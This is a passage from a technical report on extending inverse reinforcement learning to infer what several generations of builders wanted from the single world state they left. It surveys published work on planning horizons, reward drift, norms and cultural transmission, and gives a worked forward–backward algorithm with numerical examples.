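The data favour Persson and Svensson. Compared with a council certain to stay in office, a right-wing council certain to lose raised its debt by 15 percent, and a left-wing one lowered its debt by 11 percent. Nobody can observe how likely a council thought it was to lose, so Pettersson Lidbom used actual election results and corrected for error with each municipality's average turnover rate. This correction works only if lasting differences between municipalities affect debt solely through electoral risk. He tested that assumption and could not reject it, though he grants that it may be problematic. Some other trait of politically unstable towns could explain the result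 only if it pushed borrowing in opposite directions under left-wing and right-wing councils. Four earlier studies, using American or international data, had found no systematic evidence of strategic debt.

The same regressions provide a rare measurement of inheritance. About 70 percent of a municipality's debt carried over from one election period to the next, so roughly half of the debt one council left would remain after six years.

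#### How a strategic bequest misleads

Physical features can restrain successors too. Suppose a parish wants its meadow left unploughed, expects its successors to plough it, and can drag boulders onto it. The parish assigns a value of −1 to having boulders there and −1 to the work of moving them. Boulders lower the chance of ploughing from 0.9 to 0.2, and the parish values its successors leaving the meadow unploughed at 6. Placing the boulders therefore has a net value of 0.7 × 6 − 1 − 1 = 2.2, and the parish does so with probability 0.90.

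Suppose we find the boulders and assume that the parish planned only for its own lifetime. We compare two explanations, that it liked boulders (+3) or disliked them (−1). After we subtract the effort of moving them, the probabilities of finding boulders are 0.88 and 0.12, so with an even prior we would be 88 percent sure that the parish liked boulders. If we include the motive of protecting the meadow, the probabilities become 0.998 and 0.90, and we would be only 53 percent sure. The boulders are evidence that the parish cared about the meadow and distrusted its successors, but they are almost no evidence of how it felt about boulders.

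How often this matters depends on whether builders could foresee their successors' wishes. A Swedish council knows who its opponents are and when the next election is. A farmer clearing stones in 1400 could hardly have known what his great-grandchildren would want, and probably assumed they would want what he did. For most old features, it seems better to assume by default that builders planned for their own lifetimes or for like-minded heirs, and to add strategic motives where there is evidence of rivalry, such as contested estates, borders, or covenants and endowments that restrict later use.

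Inherited wealth alone may not show which assumption is right. Shubik (1980) argues in *Intergenerational Political Economy* that many plausible accounts of what links the generations are all consistent with a stable economy in which wealth passes between them. Shubik concludes that choosing among these accounts is more an empirical question than a theoretical one.

### When the planning horizon is unknown

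IRL researchers have made some progress on inferring how far ahead people plan. They usually describe this with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and multiply a reward $t$ steps in the future by $\gamma^t$. A reward ten steps away counts for 35 percent of its value when $\gamma=0.9$ and 90 percent when $\gamma=0.99$.

Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, study several experts who share one reward function but have different, unknown discount factors. One of their examples is doctors who all want patients to recover but differ in how quickly they take them off a ventilator. They aim to infer the shared reward function and each expert's discount factor from behaviour.

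They prove that a wrong guess about the discount factors has one of two consequences. Either no reward function explains the behaviour, which at least shows us that something is wrong, or exactly one does, up to a constant, and it may be the wrong one. To prove this, they write the problem as a system of linear equations. The unknowns are the reward of each state and the long-run value of each state to each expert, and there is one equation for every combination of expert, state and action. Each extra expert adds an equation for every state and action but only one unknown per state, so with enough experts, wrong discount factors usually make the equations contradict one another.

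In experiments on three small test worlds with three experts each, Yao and colleagues tried discount factors at intervals of 0.01 and found a reward function that fitted the behaviour only when all three factors were correct. When they used only two experts in the simplest world, every pair of discount factors they tried had a reward function that fitted perfectly, but about 40 percent of those reward functions did badly when transferred to new tasks.

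The algorithms worked less well than the equations suggest. A straightforward extension of an older method could assign the same discount factor to several experts, so it could not explain why they behaved differently. In the simplest world, the corrected version ranked the experts correctly by patience but did not recover their exact discount factors. The learned rewards mostly transferred well to similar tasks. Yao and colleagues also prove that maximising the likelihood may fail to reproduce the experts' behaviour when discount factors are unknown. Their likelihood weights each choice by the discount factor being estimated. The many-builder likelihood is a product over histories without those weights, so the result may not apply to it.

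A different result comes from Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They find that IRL often imitates an expert better when it assumes a shorter horizon than the expert really had. Their explanation is overfitting. A person who plans far ahead could have good reasons for almost any pattern of behaviour, so with little data a long horizon lets the method fit accidents. They prove a bound on the value that the learned policy gives up, which holds with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$:

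$$\text{loss}\le\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{|S|\,|\Pi_\gamma|}{\varepsilon}}+\frac{\gamma_0-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_0)(1-\gamma)}R_{\max}.$$

$R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $N$ the number of recorded choices, $|S|$ the number of states, $\gamma_0$ the expert's true discount factor and $\gamma$ the assumed one. $|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of policies that could be optimal for some reward. Xu and colleagues prove that this number grows with $\gamma$ under a condition on the rewards. Raising $\gamma$ therefore increases the first term, which measures error in the learned reward, and decreases the second, which measures the loss from planning with the wrong horizon.

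The bound is too loose to help choose a horizon. If $\gamma_0=0.99$ and $\gamma=0.9$, its second term is 90 times $R_{\max}$, while the most that any policy can earn is 100 times $R_{\max}$. The experiments are better evidence. In four kinds of gridworld with a true discount factor of 0.99, the best assumed discount factor was below 0.99 for every amount of data and for both algorithms tested. It was fairly high when data were very scarce, fell as more data were added, and then rose again. Xu and colleagues were able to find a good discount factor by fitting the reward to 80 percent of the recorded choices and checking its predictions on the rest.

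Xu and colleagues change only how far ahead the expert looks, whereas shortening the horizon in RLSP also shortens the time that Alice has been acting, which removes evidence. Their result therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with the RLSP tests, where too short a horizon always hurt. They also score their method by how well it predicts actions, and a discount factor chosen for that purpose may be a poor estimate of how far ahead the expert really planned. This matters if we want to know whether the builders of a sea wall were thinking of their grandchildren.

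Both papers start from recorded choices, but a world state contains none. When a finished wall is the only trace of its builders, we cannot hold back a fifth of their choices for testing, though we might fit the model on some farms or streets and test it on others with the same builders. Yao and colleagues recover discount factors only because their experts share one reward. They leave to future work the case where rewards and horizons both vary, which is usual for successive generations.

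## Modelling how preferences change between generations

The likelihood for many builders gives every generation its own reward weights, $\theta_1$ to $\theta_n$, and so far nothing connects them. One observed state cannot determine that many numbers. To make progress, we need an assumption about how the wishes of one generation relate to those of the next, which the wall example reduced to a single persistence rate. More generally, the assumption is a probability distribution for $\theta_{i+1}$ given what came before, and it adds one factor to the likelihood at each handover:

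$$p(s_0)=\sum_{h_0,\dots,h_{n-1}}\int p(h_0)\,p(\theta_1)\prod_{i=1}^{n}q_i(h_i\mid h_{i-1};\theta_i)\prod_{i=1}^{n-1}p(\theta_{i+1}\mid\theta_i,h_i)\;d\theta_1\cdots d\theta_n .$$

As before, $q_i$ is the probability that generation $i$ turned the state it inherited into the state it left. The last factor is the model of drift, which has five main candidates. IRL researchers have published versions of several of them for a single person or animal. Applying them to generations of builders is this report's own extension, and the small numerical examples below are illustrative calculations, not published results.

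### Constant rewards and shared rewards

The simplest model is a constant reward, $\theta_{i+1}=\theta_i$, which extends RLSP's assumption over many lifetimes. It fits preferences that hardly vary, such as wanting a dry house, and short periods in which the same family was in charge. If the reward is constant, we can combine every generation's choices as evidence about the same weights. But the model repeats the mistake about Alice's furniture if preferences changed between generations.

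The next candidate splits each generation's reward into a part that everyone shares and a part of its own:

$$\theta_i=\varphi+\delta_i .$$

Here $\varphi$ is the same for all generations and each $\delta_i$ is an independent draw. Shah and colleagues proposed this split for a room with several creators. "Frame" conditions, such as not breaking vases, go in $\varphi$, and each person's task goes in $\delta_i$. A robot could then optimise $\varphi+\lambda\theta_{\text{spec}}$, so that Alice's task would no longer conflict with its instructions.

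This model fits a village where each generation had its own projects but everybody wanted a clean well. Unusually, it also implies that evidence about past preferences does not become less informative with age. Suppose the shared part accounts for 80 percent of the variance in some weight. Knowing exactly what one earlier generation wanted would then explain 64 percent of the variance in what people want today, whether that generation lived last century or a thousand years ago. Knowing four earlier generations would explain 75 percent, and ten would explain 78 percent. The limit is 80 percent, because the remaining variance is specific to today's people and can't be predicted from the past.

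The shared part may be a rule rather than something people want. If every house on a street stands six metres back from the road, the owners may all have liked front gardens, or they may all have obeyed the same rule. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, separate the two by treating norms as constraints on everyone in a setting and desires as belonging to individuals. They recruited 200 people in the United States to judge two stories. In one, a diner leaves a tray on the table, and a stranger either asks the diner to return it or says nothing. In the other, a pedestrian drops paper in the street. Participants rated how likely it was that a norm existed and what each character wanted.

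Participants lowered their estimate of the norm when somebody broke it and raised it again when a stranger objected. Tan and Ong compared the ratings with three Bayesian models. In one, the norm changes what people want and also affects their actions directly. The other two each include only one of these effects. All three matched the ratings closely, with correlations between 0.83 and 0.98. The model with both effects did best on littering and worst on trays, where a model with desires but no norm did equally well. The experiment therefore supports separating norms from desires but doesn't settle how they are connected. It also studied how people infer norms, which doesn't establish that their inferences are right.

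One result creates a problem for the formula above. Participants thought people were more likely to want to return a tray if a norm required it. If the participants are right, a long-lasting norm will shape what individuals want, so $\varphi$ and $\delta_i$ will not be independent.

### Gradual drift

If tastes change slowly, each generation resembles the one before it more than it resembles distant ancestors. A standard way to write this is

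$$\theta_{i+1}=\mu+\rho\,(\theta_i-\mu)+\varepsilon_i,\qquad \varepsilon_i\sim\mathcal N\big(0,(1-\rho^2)\sigma^2\big),$$

where $\mu$ is the long-run average, $\rho$ is the correlation between neighbouring generations and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of preferences around the average. The noise term has exactly the size needed to keep that variance the same in every generation, which is what statisticians mean by a *stationary* model. Gradual drift fits matters of degree, such as how much privacy people want or how much noise they will put up with. If we know the latest generation's weights exactly, its predecessors tell us nothing more about the next one.

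The best-known IRL method with gradual drift comes from neuroscience. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (2022), wanted to model mice whose goals change as they become thirsty, tired or curious. They write the reward at time $t$ as a mixture of a few "goal maps", each of which assigns a reward to every place in the maze:

$$r_t(s)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_{k,t}\,u_k(s),\qquad \alpha_{k,t}=\alpha_{k,t-1}+\epsilon_k .$$

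The maps $u_k$ stay fixed over time while their weights $\alpha_{k,t}$ follow a random walk, moving a small random amount at each step. With two maps, a world with 25 squares and 50 time steps has 150 unknowns, instead of the 1,250 it would have with a separate reward for each square at each step. The algorithm alternates between improving the maps and improving the weights until neither changes.

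They first tested the method on 200 simulated runs in a five-by-five gridworld, where the agent's interest moved from water to home. It recovered both the maps and the changing weights. They then applied it to two groups of ten mice that explored a 127-node labyrinth in the dark for seven hours. One group was short of water and had a water port in the maze. For those mice, the method found "water" and "home" maps, and it also found an "explore" map for one of the groups. Nobody knows a mouse's true reward, so the simulations are the only direct check on accuracy.

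A random walk is a better model of how preferences change over seven hours in a maze than over seven centuries in a valley. Its spread grows with every step, so over a long history it allows preferences far more extreme than any we see now. The stationary version avoids this by pulling preferences back towards an average, but we then have to estimate that average.

### Rare switches

Conquests, religious conversions and sales can change the wishes behind a place at a stroke. A model for such histories keeps the old weights most of the time and occasionally draws new ones:

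$$\theta_{i+1}=\begin{cases}\theta_i & \text{with probability }1-\kappa,\\ \text{a fresh draw from }p(\theta) & \text{with probability }\kappa.\end{cases}$$

The difficulty is finding the switches. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, start from a known result about how much freedom a changing reward leaves. Suppose we know exactly how someone behaves in every situation at every moment, so that we have the full policy $\pi_t$. Then for any value function $\nu$ we care to choose, the rewards

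$$r_t(s,a)=\log\pi_t(a\mid s)+\nu_t(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}[\nu_{t+1}(s')]$$

explain the behaviour perfectly. With 25 squares and 50 time steps, we could choose 1,250 numbers freely and still have a perfect explanation.

Shehab and colleagues choose the explanation in which the reward changes least often. Their algorithm starts at the final time step and works backwards for as long as one fixed reward can explain the behaviour. When no fixed reward can, it records a switch and begins a new interval. They prove that this procedure finds the smallest number of switches and that the computation stays manageable as the problem grows.

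They tested the algorithm in a gridworld where the reward switched five times in 50 steps. Given the exact policy, the algorithm found all five switches. When it had to estimate the policy from recorded runs, it needed eight million runs to do as well. With one million runs, it found an average of 3.5 switches, and with 200,000, an average of 1.1. It never reported more switches than there were, so its errors always understated how often the reward changed. The algorithm would never have to report a switch from a single observed state, because any reachable state is possible under some fixed reward.

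Their second method no longer assumes that switches are rare. It assumes instead, as Ashwood and colleagues do, that the rewards at all times are mixtures of a few features. They don't need to know the features or how the weights on them change. They put the reward at each time step into one column of a matrix and look for a low-rank matrix, one whose columns are all combinations of a few basic columns. Minimising the rank directly is too hard, so they minimise the sum of the matrix's singular values.

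Shehab and colleagues tested whether the learned rewards would transfer by using them in two new gridworlds, one with barriers and one with sticky squares, and measuring how well the resulting policies predicted the true agent's behaviour. With barriers, their method scored −1.252 (higher is better), and the true reward scored −1.250. Ashwood and colleagues' method scored −1.355, worse than the −1.324 of an ordinary method with one fixed reward. With sticky squares, Ashwood and colleagues' method did better than the fixed-reward method. The fixed-reward method had an advantage because Shehab and colleagues gave it the true features.

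A small set of underlying concerns could also help in modelling builders. Ten generations that each weigh six features have sixty weights between them. If those weights reflect two concerns, such as safety and status, whose importance varies between generations, 32 numbers are enough to describe them. Twenty give the importance of each concern to each generation, and twelve give the weight each concern puts on each feature.

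*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) also uses discrete switches between distinct reward functions instead of smooth drift. Its tests include mice choosing between two options whose payoffs change.

Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, studies an algorithm that watches other agents learn and does not know that their reward is switching. The agents adjust their behaviour to increase their reward, and the algorithm sees noisy estimates of the direction in which the reward increases. The reward jumps between a finite number of forms, following a Markov chain that the algorithm knows nothing about. Krishnamurthy proves that the algorithm's result depends on how fast the reward jumps compared with how fast the algorithm updates.

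If jumps are much rarer than updates, the observer in effect faces a single fixed reward. If the two rates are similar, the estimate follows the jumps. If jumps are much more frequent, the estimate settles on an average of all the rewards, weighted by the share of time each applies. These results hold in the limit of very small update steps, and no data accompany them.

By analogy, if an estate has changed hands many times, a model that assumes a fixed reward may recover only the average of its owners' preferences. If half the owners wanted woodland as strongly as the other half wanted pasture, that average would show no preference between the two.

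### Preferences shaped by the inherited world

In all the models so far, people get their preferences from their predecessors or from chance, and the surroundings play no part. But people often come to like what they grew up with. We can let the inherited state affect the next generation's weights directly:

$$\theta_{i+1}=A\,\theta_i+B\,f(h_i)+\varepsilon_i .$$

The matrix $A$ describes how much people take from their predecessors' attitudes, and $B$ describes how much they take from the features around them. A negative entry in $B$ means people react against what they grew up with. This model fits things people get used to, such as local food, street noise and the height of buildings.

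Suppose a governor puts up a tower that nobody in the town wants. If preferences have a persistence rate of 0.9 and surroundings have no effect, the next generation dislikes the tower with probability 0.9. If instead people who grow up with a tower like it with probability 0.8, whatever their parents thought, the next generation probably likes it. The two models give opposite answers for the same state and recorded history.

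The same mechanism can preserve a feature even if there was no initial demand for it. Suppose people like towers with probability 0.8 if they grow up with one and 0.2 if they don't. A generation that likes towers leaves the town with one 90 percent of the time, and a generation that dislikes them does so 10 percent of the time. A town that starts with a tower then has one a generation later with probability 0.74, compared with 0.26 for a town that starts without one, even though people in both towns respond to their surroundings in the same way. Treating each generation's approval as separate evidence that the tower suits people would therefore count the governor's decision several times.

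This is also the hardest model to compute with, because the state and the weights now influence each other at every handover and we have to track them together. The closest published work is *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (2025), which combines switching rewards with a dependence on what an animal has already experienced. It includes this dependence because mice base new decisions on their past rewards and choices as well as their present situation. However, a mouse's memory of its own choices differs from the effect of a childhood home on a generation.

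### Changed wishes or better knowledge

People also change what they build because they learn something. Suppose lead pipes save a builder effort worth 2 units of utility, and poisoned water would reduce utility by 10. A generation that thinks there is a 1 percent chance of poisoning expects a net gain of 1.9, so by the Boltzmann rule it uses lead with probability 0.87. A generation that thinks the chance is 90 percent expects a net loss of 7 and uses lead with probability of about 0.001. Both generations want clean water equally, but a model without beliefs would imply that people used to like lead and then stopped.

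To allow for this, we can give each generation its own beliefs $\hat{\mathcal T}_i$ about how the world works, use those beliefs to compute its policy, and use the true dynamics $\mathcal T$ to model what actually happened. This adds unknowns to a problem that already has too many. Whether knowledge or preferences changed also affects which evidence we should use, because the grandchildren's choices are good evidence of what their grandparents would have chosen with more knowledge only if preferences stayed the same.

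Records of real decisions show how hard it is to separate the two. *Inverse Contextual Bandits* (Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2022) studied which patients received donated livers in the United States, using data on people who registered for a transplant between 1995 and 2020. Its model assumes that doctors have a fixed aim but changing beliefs about which patients will benefit. The model describes each possible match by eight features, including the patient's age, creatinine (a measure of kidney function) and INR (a measure of how slowly blood clots).

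INR and creatinine were among the least important features in 2000. Both gained importance over the following years, lost some towards the end of the decade, and rose again from 2015. These changes match the history of medical policy, although the algorithm had no information about it. In 2002, the authorities introduced the MELD score for the severity of liver disease, which relies heavily on INR and creatinine. Doctors then increasingly used exceptions to the score, and exceptions were capped in 2015. Bilirubin, which is also part of the score, did not become more important until 2008. Hüyük and colleagues suggest that its smaller weight in the score may explain the delay.

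Hüyük and colleagues describe these curves as changing knowledge, but that is an assumption of the model. Doctors may have learned that INR predicts survival, come to care more about the sickest patients, or simply followed the new rules. The version of the method that produced the curves models beliefs as a random walk, using almost the same mathematics that Ashwood and colleagues use for changing rewards. We cannot tell from the choices alone whether beliefs or rewards changed. Hüyük and colleagues acknowledge that their method describes how people effectively behave and do not claim that it identifies people's real intentions.

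Their simulations suggest that ignoring change can do less harm than dividing a record into periods and treating each as unrelated to the others. They created seven artificial decision-makers, matched organs to real patient records according to each one's policy, and measured the error in the recovered beliefs. Assuming one fixed reward for the whole record gave errors between 0.15 and 0.26. Cutting the record into five intervals and fitting each separately gave errors between 0.29 and 0.37, and ten intervals were worse still. The random-walk version, which links estimates for neighbouring moments, had errors between 0.13 and 0.20 and worked even for a decision-maker who changed suddenly. Each test was run only five times.

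#### What a learner's choices can reveal

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves what an observer can and cannot infer about someone who is still learning. The learner has a fixed true reward and receives feedback after each action, while the observer sees only the actions. The paper considers two types of learner. A *no-regret* learner may make mistakes early on, but its average loss per step, compared with the best possible behaviour, shrinks to zero. A *Boltzmann-rational* learner applies the Boltzmann rule to its own estimates of the rewards, and those estimates approach the true values.

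| What the observer wants to recover | No-regret learner | Boltzmann-rational learner |
|---|---|---|
| The best action | possible | open |
| The probabilities of a Boltzmann-rational agent's choices | impossible | open |
| The size of each reward | impossible | possible |

"Possible" means that the observer's average error shrinks to zero over time. To find the best action of a no-regret learner with one repeated choice, the observer can assume that the learner's most recent action is the best one. The observer's total loss is then at most one unit more than the bound on the learner's total loss. But no method can recover the sizes of the rewards for every no-regret learner. One possible reason is that someone who has found the best of five paths and always takes it gives us no further information about how bad the other four are.

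A Boltzmann-rational learner still sometimes takes worse paths, and we can infer how much it values each path from how often it takes it. If it takes one path 70 times in 100 and another 20 times, and $\beta=1$, we estimate that the first is worth $\ln(70/20)\approx1.25$ more. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that matching the observed frequencies in this way works even though the early choices reflect poor knowledge, because the errors fade as the learner improves. They conjecture that the open cases also have positive answers.

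For builders, this means a settled practice can show which option people ended up preferring without showing how strongly. The possibility results also depend on the true reward staying fixed. If knowledge and preferences both change, averaging over a long record mixes the preferences of different periods.

All these methods, from the mouse maze to the transplant data, use behaviour recorded over time, which a single world state does not provide. Krishnamurthy's algorithm uses gradients instead of actions, but these also arrive as a sequence. We can borrow the methods' assumptions about how rewards change, but we can't expect the accuracy they achieved with hundreds or millions of recorded runs. With one state, much of the information that came from data in those experiments must come from the choice of drift model, so we need outside evidence about how attitudes pass between generations.

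### How attitudes pass from one generation to the next

Economists have a standard model of parents passing on traits, from Bisin and Verdier's *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences* (2001). A child takes on its parents' trait directly with probability $d$. Otherwise, the child copies a random member of the population. If a share $x$ of the population has the trait, then the child of a parent who has it ends up with it with probability

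$$d+(1-d)\,x .$$

With $d=0.6$, this is 0.96 for a trait that 90 percent of people have and 0.64 for a trait that 10 percent have. The rate at which a trait persists within families therefore depends on how common it is, and a rare trait dies out more easily in any given family. In Bisin and Verdier's model, parents choose how much effort to put into raising $d$. Parents with a rare trait have more reason to make this effort, because their children are less likely to pick up the trait from other people, and this can preserve minority traits indefinitely. Parents judge their children's choices by their own preferences, much as the planners in the previous section judged their successors' world by $\theta_i$.

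The model also separates families from populations. If parents with trait $a$ succeed with probability $d_a$ and the others with $d_b$, the share with trait $a$ in the next generation is

$$x'=x+x(1-x)(d_a-d_b).$$

When $d_a=d_b$, the share stays the same however often individual children's preferences differ from their parents'. A town's pooled reward could therefore stay constant for centuries while almost every family changed its preferences at some point.

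A different account starts from how people learn. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (2007), Griffiths and Kalish consider a chain of learners. Each learner sees examples produced by the previous one, infers a hypothesis that explains them, and produces examples for the next. All the learners have the same prior, meaning the same expectations before they see any examples. If each learner picks a hypothesis with probability equal to its posterior probability, then over time the probability of each hypothesis appearing in the chain approaches its prior probability, regardless of which hypothesis the first learner held.

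The proof takes one line. If $p(\eta)$ is the prior over hypotheses $\eta$ and $y$ the examples, then a learner whose predecessor's hypothesis follows the prior will pick hypothesis $\eta'$ with probability

$$\sum_{\eta}p(\eta)\sum_y p(y\mid\eta)\,p(\eta'\mid y)=\sum_y p(y)\,p(\eta'\mid y)=p(\eta').$$

Suppose a farmyard can be square or round, and everyone starts out expecting square ones with probability 0.7. Each generation sees one example from its predecessors, which reflects their intention 80 percent of the time. If the founder firmly favours round yards, the probability that successors favour square ones is 0.48 after one generation, 0.63 after two and 0.69 after four. By then, the layout reflects what learners find natural and provides almost no evidence about the founder.

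The result depends on how people choose. If each generation adopts the likelier hypothesis, the same farmyards settle at 50 percent square, and the outcome doesn't reflect the prior. The model also leaves out feedback from the world, such as farmers noticing that a yard floods.

Thompson and Griffiths added a goal in *Human biases limit cumulative innovation* (2021), an experiment with 1,250 participants. People inherited a solution from earlier participants and searched for good virtual technologies in one of four environments. Chains of participants ended up with worse solutions in environments that did not match people's biases. The inherited solutions therefore reflected people's biases as well as their goals. If we read an old design only as evidence of what its makers wanted, we will mistake some of these biases for preferences. However, the experiment covered only one laboratory task,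 and a practical failure, such as a barn collapsing, may correct a bias more strongly than a low score does.

### How much the rate of change matters

Researchers have measured real persistence, though in attitudes more general than a liking for walls. In *The Intergenerational Transmission of Risk and Trust Attitudes* (2012), Dohmen and colleagues used a large German household survey to compare parents with their children. Children tended to resemble their parents in how willing they were to take risks and to trust others. Attitudes in the surrounding region also predicted the children's attitudes, which fits Bisin and Verdier's model, in which both family and neighbours influence children.

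We cannot simply use such a parent–child correlation as $\rho$, because it describes how individuals differ within a population at roughly one time, while the drift model describes how the population as a whole changes. The equation for $x'$ shows that families can vary a great deal while the population stays the same. A weak parent–child correlation is therefore compatible with very persistent public preferences.

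Giuliano and Nunn's *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change* (2021) is closer to what we need, because it compares whole populations to find out when traditions persist. They measured how much the climate had varied from one generation to the next in the places where people's ancestors lived. Populations whose ancestors had a less stable climate now attach less importance to tradition, and their customs have persisted less. They test the explanation that inherited customs are a better guide when conditions stay the same. If that is right, the persistence rate differs between places, and we should not use one figure everywhere.

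Small differences in the rate of drift have large effects over several generations. In the stationary drift model, the correlation between preferences $k$ generations apart is $\rho^k$, so one generation's preferences explain a share $\rho^{2k}$ of the variance in the other's. With a correlation of 0.8 per generation, the preferences of builders four generations back, about 120 years ago at thirty years per generation, explain only $0.8^8\approx17$ percent of the variance in present preferences. With 0.9 they explain 43 percent, and with 0.5 less than half of one percent.

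For an attitude that people either have or lack, with both equally common, a correlation of 0.8 between successive generations is equivalent to a persistence rate of 0.9. Today's people then have a 70 percent chance of sharing the attitude of builders four generations back, compared with 50 percent by chance.

The form of the model matters as much as the rate of change. The table below shows how much of the variance in present preferences we could explain if we knew exactly what one earlier generation wanted. In every model except the constant reward, the preferences of neighbouring generations have a correlation of 0.8.

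| Generations back | Constant reward | Shared part plus own part | Gradual drift | Rare switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| 2 | 100% | 64% | 41% | 41% |
| 4 | 100% | 64% | 17% | 17% |
| 10 | 100% | 64% | 1% | 1% |

Comparing neighbouring generations would not distinguish the last three columns, yet after ten generations they range from 64 percent to 1 percent. Gradual drift and rare switches have the same figures throughout but different implications. Under drift, in every town, what builders wanted four generations ago is a weak clue to what people want now. Under rare switches, there is a 41 percent chance that no switch has happened and people today want exactly what those builders wanted, and a 59 percent chance that their wishes are unrelated to the builders'. A record of a conquest or a change of ownership would then be more useful than a better estimate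 of what the builders wanted.

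## Computing what the builders wanted

Once we have a model of how builders act and a model of drift, we can calculate what each generation probably wanted, but the number of possible histories makes this difficult. If each of eight generations could have had any of ten reward functions, there are 100 million possible sequences, and each could have led to the present through many different handover states.

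In a world small enough to list every state, we can compute the exact answer without going through the sequences one by one. The method below adapts the forward–backward algorithm, which statisticians use to infer a hidden sequence when each item depends only on the one before. We constructed the adaptation to builders and the worked numbers in this section ourselves rather than taking them from published results.

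### An exact method for small worlds

The algorithm keeps a table with one entry for each combination of world state and candidate reward. The entry $F_i(h,\theta)$ is the probability that generation $i$ inherits state $h$ and has reward $\theta$. As before, $q_i(h'\mid h;\theta)$ is the probability that a generation with reward $\theta$ turns $h$ into $h'$.

1. Fill in the table for the first generation from the priors: $F_1(h,\theta)=p(h_0=h)\,p(\theta)$.
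2. Let the generation act. For each reward, add up the ways of reaching each new state: $F_i^{+}(h',\theta)=\sum_h F_i(h,\theta)\,q_i(h'\mid h;\theta)$.
3. Apply the drift model to get the next generation's table: $F_{i+1}(h',\theta')=\sum_\theta F_i^{+}(h',\theta)\,p(\theta'\mid\theta,h')$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the last generation has acted. There is no drift after that.
5. Keep only the entries for the observed state, $F_n^{+}(s_0,\theta)$. Their sum is $p(s_0)$, and dividing each entry by it gives the probability of each reward for the last generation.
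6. Work backwards to find how likely each generation's situation was to lead to the observed state. For the last generation, $R_n(h,\theta)=q_n(s_0\mid h;\theta)$. For earlier ones, $R_i(h,\theta)=\sum_{h'}q_i(h'\mid h;\theta)\sum_{\theta'}p(\theta'\mid\theta,h')\,R_{i+1}(h',\theta')$.
7. Combine the two passes to get every generation's reward: $p(\theta_i=\theta\mid s_0)=\sum_h F_i(h,\theta)\,R_i(h,\theta)\,/\,p(s_0)$.

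We can try this on the wall with no date, using three generations and a persistence rate of 0.9. After the first generation acts, the entries are 0.440 for people who like walls and have one, 0.060 for people who like walls and have none, 0.024 for people who dislike walls and have one, and 0.476 for people who dislike walls and have none. Drift then moves a tenth of each group to the other attitude, which changes the entries to 0.399, 0.101, 0.065 and 0.435, in the same order.

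After the third generation acts, the two entries with a wall are 0.493 for people who like it and 0.123 for people who don't. Their sum, 0.616, is the probability of a wall. Given that there is a wall, the third generation likes it with probability 0.493/0.616 = 0.80. The backward pass gives the corresponding probabilities for the earlier generations.

| Generation | Probability that it liked walls | Probability that a wall stood when it finished |
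|---|---|---|
| First | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Second | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Third | 0.80 | 1 |

The last column is a rough date for the wall, which comes free with the calculation.

Attitudes tend to persist, so if one generation liked walls, the generations before and after it probably did too. We therefore should not multiply the figures for separate generations together. Doing so would give a probability of 0.50 that all three generations liked walls, when the correct figure is 0.66. To answer questions about whole sequences, we can sample complete histories from the tables. We sample the last generation's reward from the result of step 5, then work backwards, sampling each earlier handover state and reward in proportion to its probability given everything sampled so far.

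### What the calculation costs

We save work by pooling histories that reach the same handover state with the same current reward, much as RLSP pools histories for Alice. Step 3 compares each of ten old rewards with each of ten new ones, which makes 100 pairs per state. Eight generations have seven handovers, so we compare 700 pairs per state instead of 100 million sequences. With sixteen generations, the work roughly doubles, while the number of sequences rises to ten quadrillion.

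Step 2 requires a policy for each candidate reward. If every generation has the same length and faces the same options, we can use the same ten policies for the whole history. Within each generation, we can compute $q_i$ with the forward recursion that Shah and colleagues use for Alice.

The method still has to list the states. A site with 20 features that are each present or absent has about a million states, so a table with ten rewards has about ten million entries. With 40 features, the table has 11 trillion entries. Distinguishing rewards more finely also takes more computation. If we allow five possible weights for each of six features, we get 15,625 candidate rewards and have to compare 244 million pairs for every state at every handover.

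When there are too many candidate rewards to list, we can sample them. The sampler that Shah and colleagues tried for Alice starts from random weights $\theta$, proposes a small random change, and recomputes the policy and the probability of the observed state. It always accepts the new weights if they are more probable, and accepts them half the time if they are half as probable. The weights it visits approximate the full range of plausible rewards, which Shah and colleagues suggest a robot could use to decide what to ask Alice. For builders, each proposal would have to change part of a sequence of rewards, and the sampler could take a long time to move between very different explanations.

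### When the shortcut works

The recursion requires drift to depend only on the previous generation's reward and the state it handed over. If people tended to rebel against their parents and return to their grandparents' tastes, we would have to track the rewards of two generations at once, which means 100 pairs instead of ten candidates.

The model with a shared part and an individual part also violates this condition, because the eighth generation resembles the first as closely as it resembles the seventh. To fix this, we can run the recursion once for each candidate value of the shared part $\varphi$, then average the results, weighting each by the prior probability of that value times the probability of the observed state given that value. We can handle an unknown persistence rate or an unknown number of generations the same way.

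The other condition is that builders do not plan around particular successors. They can still plan for successors in general, as long as their expectations depend only on their own reward. A farmer who assumes his heirs will think as he does meets this condition. But if a council knows exactly which party will replace it, its choices depend on that party's actual reward, so we need both rewards in step 2. If the council's legacy also changes what its successors want, its choices and their reward depend on each other, and we have to solve a game at each handover.

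### Simulating forwards

In larger worlds, we can replace the complete table with a sample of simulated histories, which statisticians call *particles*. Each particle has a world state and a current reward. We simulate one generation's choices for every particle, draw new rewards from the drift model, and repeat until we reach the present. This requires only a simulator that runs forwards and a way to compute or approximate each policy.

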